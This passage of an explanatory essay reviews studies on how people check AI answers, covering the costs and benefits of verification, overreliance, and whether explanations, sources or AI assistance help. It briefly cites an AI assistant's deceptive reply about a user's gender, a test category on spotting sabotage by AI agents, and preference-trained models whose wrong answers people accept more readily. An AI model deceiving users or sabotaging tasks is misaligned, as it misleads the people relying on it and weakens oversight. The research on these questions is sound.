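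People can also spend time checking the wrong statements. A long answer may contain nine true statements about the law and one bad inference. Looking up the nine takes time and feels like progress, but it provides no evidence for the conclusion if they would be true whichever option was right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI system's claims. Effort helps more when the checker first works out which statement would have to be false for the other option to be right.

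The time people choose to spend is harder to learn from. The shorter conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), includes a new analysis of the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' MMLU experiment. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it wasn't, and they did best when they sent none. On the reading questions, conversation length made no significant difference.

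Participants probably asked the assistant more when they were unsure, and they would have answered those questions wrong more often anyway, so the results don't show that talking to the assistant made people less accurate. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered from memory when they could and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, because each can answer some questions that the other can't, but it requires no ability to judge the model's arguments. The advantage shrinks as models become able to answer nearly every question that their users can.

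### How machine checkers differ

When checking answers to hard problems, language models tend to reject correct ones, while people who skim an answer or defer to it tend to accept wrong ones. The models in *Variation in Verification* rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, often after solving the problem wrongly themselves, but didn't consistently miss more errors. The comparison with people is loose because that paper based difficulty on how often a range of models solved each problem, while Zhou and colleagues based it on what people expected to find hard.

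For the machine checkers, the chance of catching an error depended more on which model had made it. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a fairly weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak models often contained contradictions or other obvious errors, while those from strong models tended to follow consistently from an early mistake.

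If people have the same trouble with stronger models, they now see fewer wrong answers than Zhou and colleagues' participants did but accept a larger share of them. The total harm could still fall. For example, if a model's error rate drops from 20% to 5% while the share of wrong answers that people accept doubles from 30% to 60%, people would accept three wrong answers for every hundred answers they see, instead of six.

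## When people choose to spend the effort

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, many people say 10 cents. Simple addition shows that this is wrong, because a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. People who give the wrong answer don't do this check, though nearly all of them could do it in a few seconds.

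People who can check an answer may not choose to. Recchia and colleagues paid freelancers to research each question for 20 minutes, but most chatbot users decide for themselves whether to spend any time checking.

### What a check is worth

A check pays when

chance of error × loss from accepting an error × chance of catching it > cost of the check.

Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, accepting a wrong one costs $20, and a check catches 80% of errors. The check is then worth 0.02 × $20 × 0.8 = $0.32. For someone who values their time at $15 an hour, that is about 77 seconds. At the same error rate, watching a two-hour film to check a summary costs $30 in time and pays only if an error would cost more than $1,875. (The rule ignores false rejections. If the check also rejects 2% of right answers, and replacing each one costs $1, its value drops by about 2 cents.)

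Checking is worth less effort when errors are rarer. The same check is worth spending almost 13 minutes on if 20% of answers are wrong, but less than 8 seconds if 0.2% are.

Checkers can also choose how long to spend, and a longer check catches more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models the chance of finding an error with a curve of the same shape as the effort–accuracy curve. Checkers should continue until another second costs more than it is likely to save. In the $20 example, if finding an error takes 30 seconds on average, the best checking time is

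30 seconds × ln(chance of error / 0.625%).

The 0.625% is 30 seconds divided by 4,800 seconds, the amount of time that $20 buys. Below that error rate, checking doesn't pay.

| Answers that are wrong | Best checking time | Errors caught | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 104 seconds | 97% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 35 seconds | 69% | 0.6% |
| 0.2% | None | 0% | 0.2% |

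When the error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the checker saves time but accepts as many wrong answers as before. The exact figures depend on the shape of the curve, which Lijo assumes rather than measures.

The model also assumes that a long enough check would find any error. But a lay reader of the chemistry answer might recognise only a fifth of errors, however long they looked. If 2% of answers were wrong, this reader could find an error in only 0.4% of answers. That is below the threshold, so the reader would do best not to check. Skipping a check may therefore be sensible for someone who lacks the knowledge to spot most errors, though they might do better to ask a chemist.

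These choices depend on knowing the error rate. In the example, underestimating it loses more money than overestimating it. If 20% of answers are wrong, a checker who believes that 2% are saves 69 seconds but loses a net 84 cents per answer, because more errors get through. If 2% are wrong, a checker who believes that 20% are loses 18 cents per answer. Learning the true rate takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.625%, someone would have to check 478 answers thoroughly and find no errors.

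### Rare errors are easier to miss

If checkers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, the value of checking falls even faster. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not, knowing what share were cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. They missed fewer when cancerous cells were more common, but raised more false alarms. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate at 10% further, because the students tended to make the same mistake.

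Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, makes a similar comparison in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). Airport screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones, because they easily conclude that a rare threat isn't there.

Neither case involves checking AI answers, and the students' misses don't show that they put in less effort. When only one cell in ten is cancerous, calling the unclear ones healthy is usually right. The students may have looked just as carefully but needed stronger signs before calling a cell cancerous. The same could easily happen to someone who checks a chatbot that is nearly always right. If the chance of catching an error fell from 80% to 50% when only 0.2% of answers were wrong, the $20 check would be worth about 5 seconds instead of 8.

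### Five experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people weigh effort against benefit in this way. Across five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with a suggestion from a simulated AI. The mazes were grids of 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 squares. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Participants got feedback during practice but not during the test.

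One group saw only the suggested exit. A second group also saw a highlighted path to it, the kind of certificate that Fok and Weld describe. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. A third group got the path in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it through the maze themselves.

| Change | Easy (10×10) | Medium (25×25) | Hard (50×50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | No clear difference | No clear difference | Fewer false acceptances |
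| Highlighted path instead of written path | Not reported | Fewer false acceptances | Fewer false acceptances |
| Written path instead of no explanation | No difference found | No difference found | No difference found |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Not tested | Not tested | Fewer false acceptances |

Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. This fits the cost–benefit account, because checking a suggestion takes more work on a larger maze, while accepting it takes none. The account also explains why the highlighted path helped most on hard mazes. On an easy maze, people can find the exit about as quickly as they can trace the path, so the path saves little effort.

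Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the highlighted path to help on medium mazes too. On their statistical model's scale, the estimated reduction was 0.92 for medium mazes, compared with 1.74 for hard mazes and 0.16 for easy ones. The 95% interval for medium mazes ran from −0.31 to 2.08, so it's unclear whether the path helped there. The interval for easy mazes was even wider, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

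The third study made errors on hard mazes more obvious. In one version, the path stopped where it hit a wall, and in another, it turned blue from that point on. Nobody who saw the blue paths accepted a wrong suggestion. However, only 15 people saw them, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate of accepting wrong suggestions could be several per cent. A blue path also almost tells people that the answer is wrong. An AI system that could mark its own errors so reliably could usually avoid giving those answers.

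In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. The fifth study used effort discounting to measure how much pay 76 people would give up for an explanation. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one. At 100 credits to 10 cents, that was just under 2 cents a maze.

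### Strategy or bias

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. People accept answers without checking when checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Earlier researchers had often treated overreliance as a bias, in which an explanation makes an answer seem trustworthy merely by being there, or anchors people to the first answer they see.

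The results show that overreliance isn't fixed, but they don't rule out a bias, because a bias can also weaken when people have a reason to concentrate. A harder test is whether people put in about as much effort as the stakes justify. Participants earned roughly $12 an hour, and one suggestion in five was wrong. At that rate, a perfect check was worth about 30 seconds of a participant's time for a 50-cent bonus and 0.6 seconds for a 1-cent bonus. The first three studies offered no bonus, so checking earned participants no extra money.

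People still caught some errors in those studies, so they must have cared about something else, such as being right. A few said they enjoyed the mazes. A cost–benefit account can include such motives, but unless someone measures them separately, it can explain after the fact almost any amount of checking.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. In three experiments, people answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, known for puzzles like the bat and ball. Each question had an intuitive wrong answer and a correct one that took some thought. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one, with a short explanation.

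The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

| First experiment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

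The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot led people astray, because many would have given the intuitive wrong answer anyway. Suppose the people who consulted it would have been right 46% of the time alone. The table then implies that they were right about 19% of the time when it misled them. The chatbot would have cost them a right answer in about 27 of every 100 such consultations, while most of the others who followed it would have been wrong without it. (If people consulted it mainly on questions they found hard, the damage was smaller.)

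Even so, many people accepted answers they could have checked quickly. Checking the bat-and-ball answer takes the same single addition when it comes from a chatbot. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones that came to mind most easily, so people had little reason to suspect them. A rule for weighing effort against benefit only helps someone who first asks whether the answer might be wrong.

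In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They got fewer answers right, but the time limit had no clear effect on how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group.

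That is a large improvement, and the cost–benefit account predicts it. But people with both incentives and feedback still followed most of the wrong answers, even when checking would have been worth their time. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so a check that caught 80% of its errors was worth 0.5 × $0.20 × 0.8 = $0.08, or about 19 seconds at $15 an hour. Checking an answer like the one to the bat-and-ball problem takes less time than that. Some people may have tried to check and failed, but Shaw and Nave counted everyone who followed a wrong answer as surrendering, so their measure can't separate failed checks from skipped ones. The design also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

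These experiments partly support both views. The effort of checking and the reward clearly affect how often people accept wrong answers, but people don't seem to weigh the two carefully. People who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer.

### The disappearing "I don't know"

Someone who can't or won't check an answer can still decline to use it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how often people do this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash,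 answered the questions wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments added a financial incentive for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

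| Share of questions declined | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Reminder before every question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Reminders, and AI advice shown automatically | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Money made people slightly more willing to say "I don't know", though not in every comparison. People with AI still said it far less often than those without AI. Money also made people consult the AI less when they had the choice. With AI available, money raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14% in the three experiments. Without AI, it raised the share only in the first experiment.

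Under this payment rule, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the first experiment with money, people with AI got 17% of the questions right and about 81% wrong, for an average loss of 6.4 cents per question. Those without AI lost about 1.3 cents. The main mistake people with AI made was believing it. They rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, and answering would have been the correct choice if they had been right that often.

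Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to the AI here can't be sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Anyone who expected the AI to be right nine times in ten had good reason to use its answer and would have seen little point in checking it. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one gained 20 cents, so with a 10% chance of error, even a perfect check was worth only 2 cents, or about 5 seconds of a participant's time.

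Without money at stake, people who had no AI got 27.5% of the questions right, while those with AI got 9.2%. Some people with AI must therefore have given up answers they would have got right alone, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge. The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked elsewhere, so the experiments don't show how often people checked. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

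### What people say about their own checking

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used AI chatbots, 38% said they always check the information they get, 51% said they check selectively and 11% said they never do.

A quarter of respondents described something close to the cost–benefit rule, checking more when a mistake would matter more. One of them also checked more when they couldn't judge an answer from their own knowledge. That makes sense for facts they can look up, but with technical arguments they may spend the most time where they are least likely to find an error. Another respondent wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." This habit saves a lot of effort but misses wrong answers that seem right, such as 10 cents for the ball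 in the bat-and-ball problem.

The 38% is probably too high. Some people who said they always check also said that they accept AI-written summaries uncritically. The survey showed participants an example of a chatbot's error, which may have made their answers more cautious, and it recruited through a university, LinkedIn and email. Ryser and colleagues also cite a worldwide survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output without checking it. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since someone who usually checks may still have skipped it on occasion, but they show how much the results depend on the wording of the question.

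Warning people about errors can lead them to check answers more often, at least for some tasks. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a study in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. Students who got the warning about summaries checked them significantly more often. The warning about maths had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers. People who expect errors may still not check if checking seems too difficult or unlikely to succeed.

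### Knowing when to stop

Someone who decides to check an answer must also decide when to stop. In the essay on the Kansas Press Association's site, Feigh points out that people generally know when something they are making is finished, or at least good enough. But a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

Some checks have a clear end, such as the pizza check, which is over once the checker has compared the two areas. A search for problems in a long legal argument could continue indefinitely, because there is always another case to read or exception to look up. In Lijo's model, the checker in the $20 example should stop after 35 seconds if 2% of answers are wrong. If the search has found nothing by then, the chance of an error has fallen from 2% to about 0.6%. But calculating when to stop requires knowing how common errors are and how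 quickly this checker finds them, and few people know either.

Feigh adds that checking can feel unproductive when it finds nothing, so people may gradually become less vigilant. Even worthwhile checking finds nothing most of the time. If 2% of answers are wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, a checker finds about one error in every 63 answers. At 30 seconds per answer, that takes about half an hour, worth less than $8, to prevent a $20 loss. A checker who gives up after 20 minutes without finding an error may think the checks waste time, even though they are worth more than twice what they cost.

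## Whether explanations, sources and AI assistance make checking cheaper

Suppose an aid let the checker in the $20 example find an error in 10 seconds on average instead of 30. If 2% of answers were wrong, the best checking time would fall from 35 seconds to 23, and the checker would catch 90% of errors instead of 69%. An aid that only made answers look more trustworthy might also lead the checker to stop after 23 seconds, but finding an error would still take 30 seconds on average, so the checker would catch only 53% of errors. Because both aids save the same amount of time, an experiment has to measure how many wrong answers people accept to tell them apart.

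### Explanations

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to score whether these justifications help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater, either a person or an AI model, judges the answer alone, and the same or another rater judges it with the justification. Cases fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the verdict without the justification is right.

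| | First verdict was right | First verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | The rater should still accept it | The rater should now accept it |
| **Answer is wrong** | The rater should still reject it | The rater should now reject it |

The balanced verifiability score is the average of the four cells' accuracies once the rater has seen the justification:

score = ¼ × (sum of the four accuracies).

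A rater who accepts every answer is right in both cells of the top row and wrong in both cells of the bottom row, and so scores 0.5, the same as someone tossing a coin. This holds even if 90% of the answers are right. But equal weighting also means that the score doesn't predict how often an ordinary reader would be correct, because wrong answers that look right count for a quarter of it even if they are rare.

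Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students to judge answers to competition-level maths problems, with and without justifications. The study used 40 problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight others with justifications, had up to four minutes for each, and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% of the time with a justification.

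With 152 judgments of each kind, that gap comes to about four judgments and could easily be chance. A rough 95% interval runs from 11 points worse to 6 points better, so the study rules out a large benefit for these students but doesn't establish any harm. They had also passed an entry test on checking similar answers, and people who are worse at maths might gain more. The paper reports time only for the whole session, about 27 minutes on average, so it doesn't show whether the justifications made checking faster.

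For AI raters, justifications did replace some work. Three models that had to give a verdict immediately were right 55.0% of the time when they saw only the answer and 84.8% of the time when they also saw the justification. When they could reason first, they were right 85.0% of the time from the answer alone, so reading a justification helped them about as much as doing their own reasoning.

AI raters also produced nearly all of the paper's other scores. Their agreement with the students was moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the paper calls it high. That comparison covered only maths, so nobody knows how well the scores for factual questions would match people's judgments.

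According to these scores, more accurate models don't give justifications that are easier to check. The table shows four of the seven models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The last column covers wrong answers that raters had mistaken for correct ones when they saw the answer alone.

| Model | Answers right | Verifiability score | Hidden errors caught with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
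| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 60% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 47% |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 7% |

A model that is right 96% of the time probably makes its mistakes on a few unusually hard questions. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key, which no justification could reveal. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception to the pattern on the competition problems, where it got 90.3% right and had the highest score of all seven models, 0.833.

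In both model families that Zhu and colleagues followed, the finished model scored higher for verifiability on all four tests than the version before fine-tuning (the later stages of training), by between 0.05 and 0.13. They nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning leaves verifiability roughly flat. The stage that trains a model on preferences between answers is more worrying. On the word problems, raters caught 72% of one model's hidden errors before this stage and 60% after it. This fits the experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which people accepted more wrong answers from models that had been through similar training.

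Changing only the style didn't help much. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler wording all lowered the scores on the word problems, for all three models tested. Two methods that added information did better:

- **For maths**, a model compares the justification with other attempts at the same problem and rewrites it to point out possible errors, keeping the final answer. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08.
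- **For facts**, a stronger model checks each claim, and the rewritten justification carries a note beside any claim that is false or impossible to verify. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

The maths method didn't reliably help with facts, and on one set of factual questions it lowered a model's score by 0.07. A model's arithmetic slips often differ between attempts, but when it has a fact wrong, it may repeat the same error every time. The notes on facts avoid this problem by adding a second opinion. As with the film synopsis, the reader saves effort by trusting another source.

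### Sources

When people judged the answers, sources and explanations had different effects. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI system's answer, which was wrong half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

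The last two columns below show skill (*d*′) and habit (*k*), calculated from the published acceptance rates. A more negative *k* means a stronger tendency to accept.

| Answer came with | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Average time | *d*′ | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 78% | 58 s | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 22% | 83% | 64 s | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 27% | 68% | 79 s | 0.15 | −0.55 |
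| Both | 20% | 77% | 82 s | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Skill is negative in the first two rows because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, and didn't make checking faster or clearly better. Sources improved people's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones, but only to slightly above zero, and made checking take about 20 seconds longer.

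Explanations were also equally convincing for right and wrong answers. Without sources, people rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. They wanted to ask a follow-up question roughly two thirds of the time when they saw the answer alone and just over a quarter when it came with an explanation.

Whether explanations or sources lead to more correct final answers depends on how often the AI system is wrong. People answered correctly more often with explanations than with sources when the system was right (78% against 73%), but less often when it was wrong (17% against 32%). On these figures, sources lead to more correct final answers if more than about a quarter of the system's answers are wrong. A checker who cares more about avoiding wrong answers than about keeping right ones would prefer sources at lower error rates too.

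Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI system was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Those who opened a source also spent about a minute longer on the question. They may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference in accuracy. Even they accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. With a link to a whole page, the reader still has to find the relevant sentence, so a quotation might have worked better.

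Links can also make people more willing to accept an answer without reading the sources. People were more confident when an answer had sources, even if it was wrong, and some wrote that providing sources made an answer more credible.

People also accepted a smaller share of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share about half. Only three of the explanations contradicted themselves, and their questions may have differed in other ways. Still, 70% is high for answers that readers could refute with one division and no outside source.

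The two population figures settle the Brazil question because anyone can compare their ratio with two thirds. If reliable sources confirm both figures, almost nothing else could change the answer. Sources help less with a judgment such as "this is the director's best film." A cited review shows that one critic thinks so, but another critic may prefer an earlier film, and the checker still has to decide whose reasons are better, even if the review is quoted accurately. The chemistry answer is either true or false, but a passage about the proposed reaction may not be enough to show which.

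### Suggested answers and divided tasks

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two ways for AI to help people answer questions, using 3,957 questions and 416 people. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and with short reasons. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit, leaving the rest for them to answer. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted.

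Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the suggestions and 64.5% with the divided tasks. But on questions that Claude got wrong when it worked alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with its suggestions. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided tasks. The overall figures mostly don't show these losses because accuracy rose on the questions that the models got right.

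On 12.7% of all questions, people working without help were right and Claude was wrong. When people saw Claude's suggestions, this share fell to about 7%. A company that used these people to catch Claude's mistakes would therefore have lost nearly half of the possible corrections, even though their average score hardly changed.

The results varied a lot by task. These figures cover the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing.

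| Task | People alone | With suggestions | With divided tasks | Claude alone | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to search for | 80.4% | 53.3% | 76.7% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Cultural knowledge | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 41.6% | 48.3% | 49.2% | 47.1% |
| Bias and fairness | 37.9% | 69.0% | 72.4% | 84.5% | 72.4% |
| Choosing the better reply | 46.1% | 50.2% | 44.7% | 53.4% | 48.8% |
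| Spotting deceptive messages | 46.9% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 42.6% |
| Spotting unsafe robot plans | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.1% | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Spotting sabotage by AI agents | about 61% | 66.0% | 71.7% | 68.9% | 71.7% |

The suggestions lowered people's scores most on factual questions, by 27 points. Claude and Gemini could search the web when they worked alone on these questions, but not when they were assisting. People working alone probably looked up many of the answers, though the study did not record who did. Someone who sees three plausible names may pick one without searching. If so, the suggestions led people to rely on a model's guess from memory instead of a check they could do well.

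The largest gain was on bias and fairness, but people with help did no better there than the assisting model alone, so they could have copied its answers much more quickly without losing accuracy. This part of the test also had only 58 questions.

Offering alternatives didn't make people much better at noticing when Claude's preferred answer was wrong. When that answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, only 11% of people who chose a suggestion picked the right one when judging deception, and 16% did when choosing the better reply. They couldn't see which answer Claude preferred, so they weren't simply following its ranking. The reasons given for the wrong answer may have been more convincing.

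In one conversation, for example, an AI assistant gave an answer about eating disorders that presumed the user was male. When the user asked for a definite answer about their gender, it said it had no information. All three people working alone called this reply deceptive, which matched the answer key, and each took less than a minute. The suggestions included that reading but also an argument that the reply was truthful, and two of the three people who saw them judged it truthful.

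Dividing a question into smaller ones can introduce errors. One factual question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain musician and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini's final answer was right, but people saw only its smaller questions and some of the answers. Three people each started from a different pre-filled fact, and each named a different wrong director.

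These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the results. Each form of help also used a different model, so we can't tell whether the method or the model mattered more. "Questions the model got wrong" refers to the model's separate answer, not to the advice a particular person saw. The drop on those questions is large and appears with both methods, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain all of it, but measuring it properly would require a randomised study.

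An earlier experiment by an overlapping team had more favorable results for AI assistance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave people help on 191 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. People answered so few of these questions correctly on their own that they had few correct answers to abandon after seeing the model's.

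Xu and colleagues also tried dividing the questions into smaller ones. This improved results by 10 points on factual searches and 25 points on long reading passages, though each figure is based on 30 questions or fewer. It didn't help with detecting deception, probably because the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation, and someone could answer them all correctly without noticing that the AI system in it was acting deceptively.

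### Deciding where to look

Another kind of aid suggests what to check and lets the checker decide whether it is correct. The system in *U-Lens* marks doubtful words, sentences and passages in a long AI answer, as well as statements that seem to conflict. It ranks them, explains why each might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching the web or asking the model to clarify.

Eighteen people used the system to prepare an answer for a teammate when they couldn't check everything. Compared with a version that only labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high, it made their checking more efficient, helped them direct their effort better and lowered their workload. Both versions estimated support in the same way, so the benefit probably came from how the system organised the doubts rather than from detecting errors better.

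A good ranking finds more errors with the same number of checks, but errors can remain in the statements the user doesn't check. Suppose an answer has 30 statements, six of them wrong, and the user has time for six checks. Choosing at random finds 1.2 errors on average. If half of the six top-ranked statements are wrong, the user finds three errors, and the other three go to the teammate. The ranking also depends on signals from the model that wrote the answer, so a mistake the model made confidently may rank near the bottom. The researchers avoided nearly flawless answers, where a user would most like to know whether checking is worthwhile.

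Clarifying questions, which a chatbot asks before it answers, had a less welcome effect on people's effort. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or arranging the installation of a smart lock. Each task had three fixed requirements, and two of the three AI responses each person saw broke one of them. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone could find the error without specialist knowledge by comparing the response with the written requirements.

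People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the responses and were more satisfied with them. They also accepted more responses unchanged, including wrong ones, so they saved time at least partly by checking less, and their accuracy fell.

People missed errors more often in the parts of the response that the questions had covered. For example, a response might include the professional lock installation someone wanted but schedule the visit after the deadline. Seeing their preference in the answer may have reassured people about the whole arrangement. The responses in this group were also more tailored to each person, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more suitable answer.

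Most people in the pilot missed the errors, even though they were easy to check. Each of the 21 participants saw one error of each kind. Six noticed the broken requirement, and only one noticed the statement that contradicted its source. Yet 143 of the 180 people in the main study said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they use AI.

### Matching the aid to the check

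An aid can shorten τ on the effort–accuracy curve, so that the checker reaches a given accuracy sooner, or raise *c*, the ceiling on accuracy. None of these experiments varied the time allowed, so they don't measure either effect directly, but the tasks give some indication of which aids could have which effect.

Effort-limited checks need aids that shorten τ. Timestamps for the film summary, a quotation from the right page and a ranked list of doubtful statements all reduce searching but leave the judgement to the checker. The highlighted paths in the maze experiments worked the same way. For the smart lock, the most useful aid might be a list that puts each requirement beside the sentence meant to meet it. Giving the checker a verdict is riskier here, because they may accept it instead of doing a check they would have done well. The suggestions may have had this effect on the factual questions.

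Helping people who lack the knowledge to check an answer is harder, since they have to recognise something they couldn't recognise before. Sometimes a short explanation is enough, such as a note that "scalar" means spin 0. Showing them the AI's evidence without its conclusion may also help. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw only its search results and evidence.

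For the chemistry answer, a lay reader might do best with notes from a second checker, either a chemist or another AI system. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and the second checker flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. If the reader rejects every flagged answer, only 2.3% of the answers they accept will be wrong. This improves accuracy a lot for very little effort, though the reader hasn't judged any of the chemistry. If the second checker tends to miss the same errors as the first system and flags only 20% of the wrong answers, 8.6% of the accepted answers will be wrong, which is barely better than accepting everything. The notes may look equally expert in both cases, so someone needs to have tested the second checker on answers with known errors.
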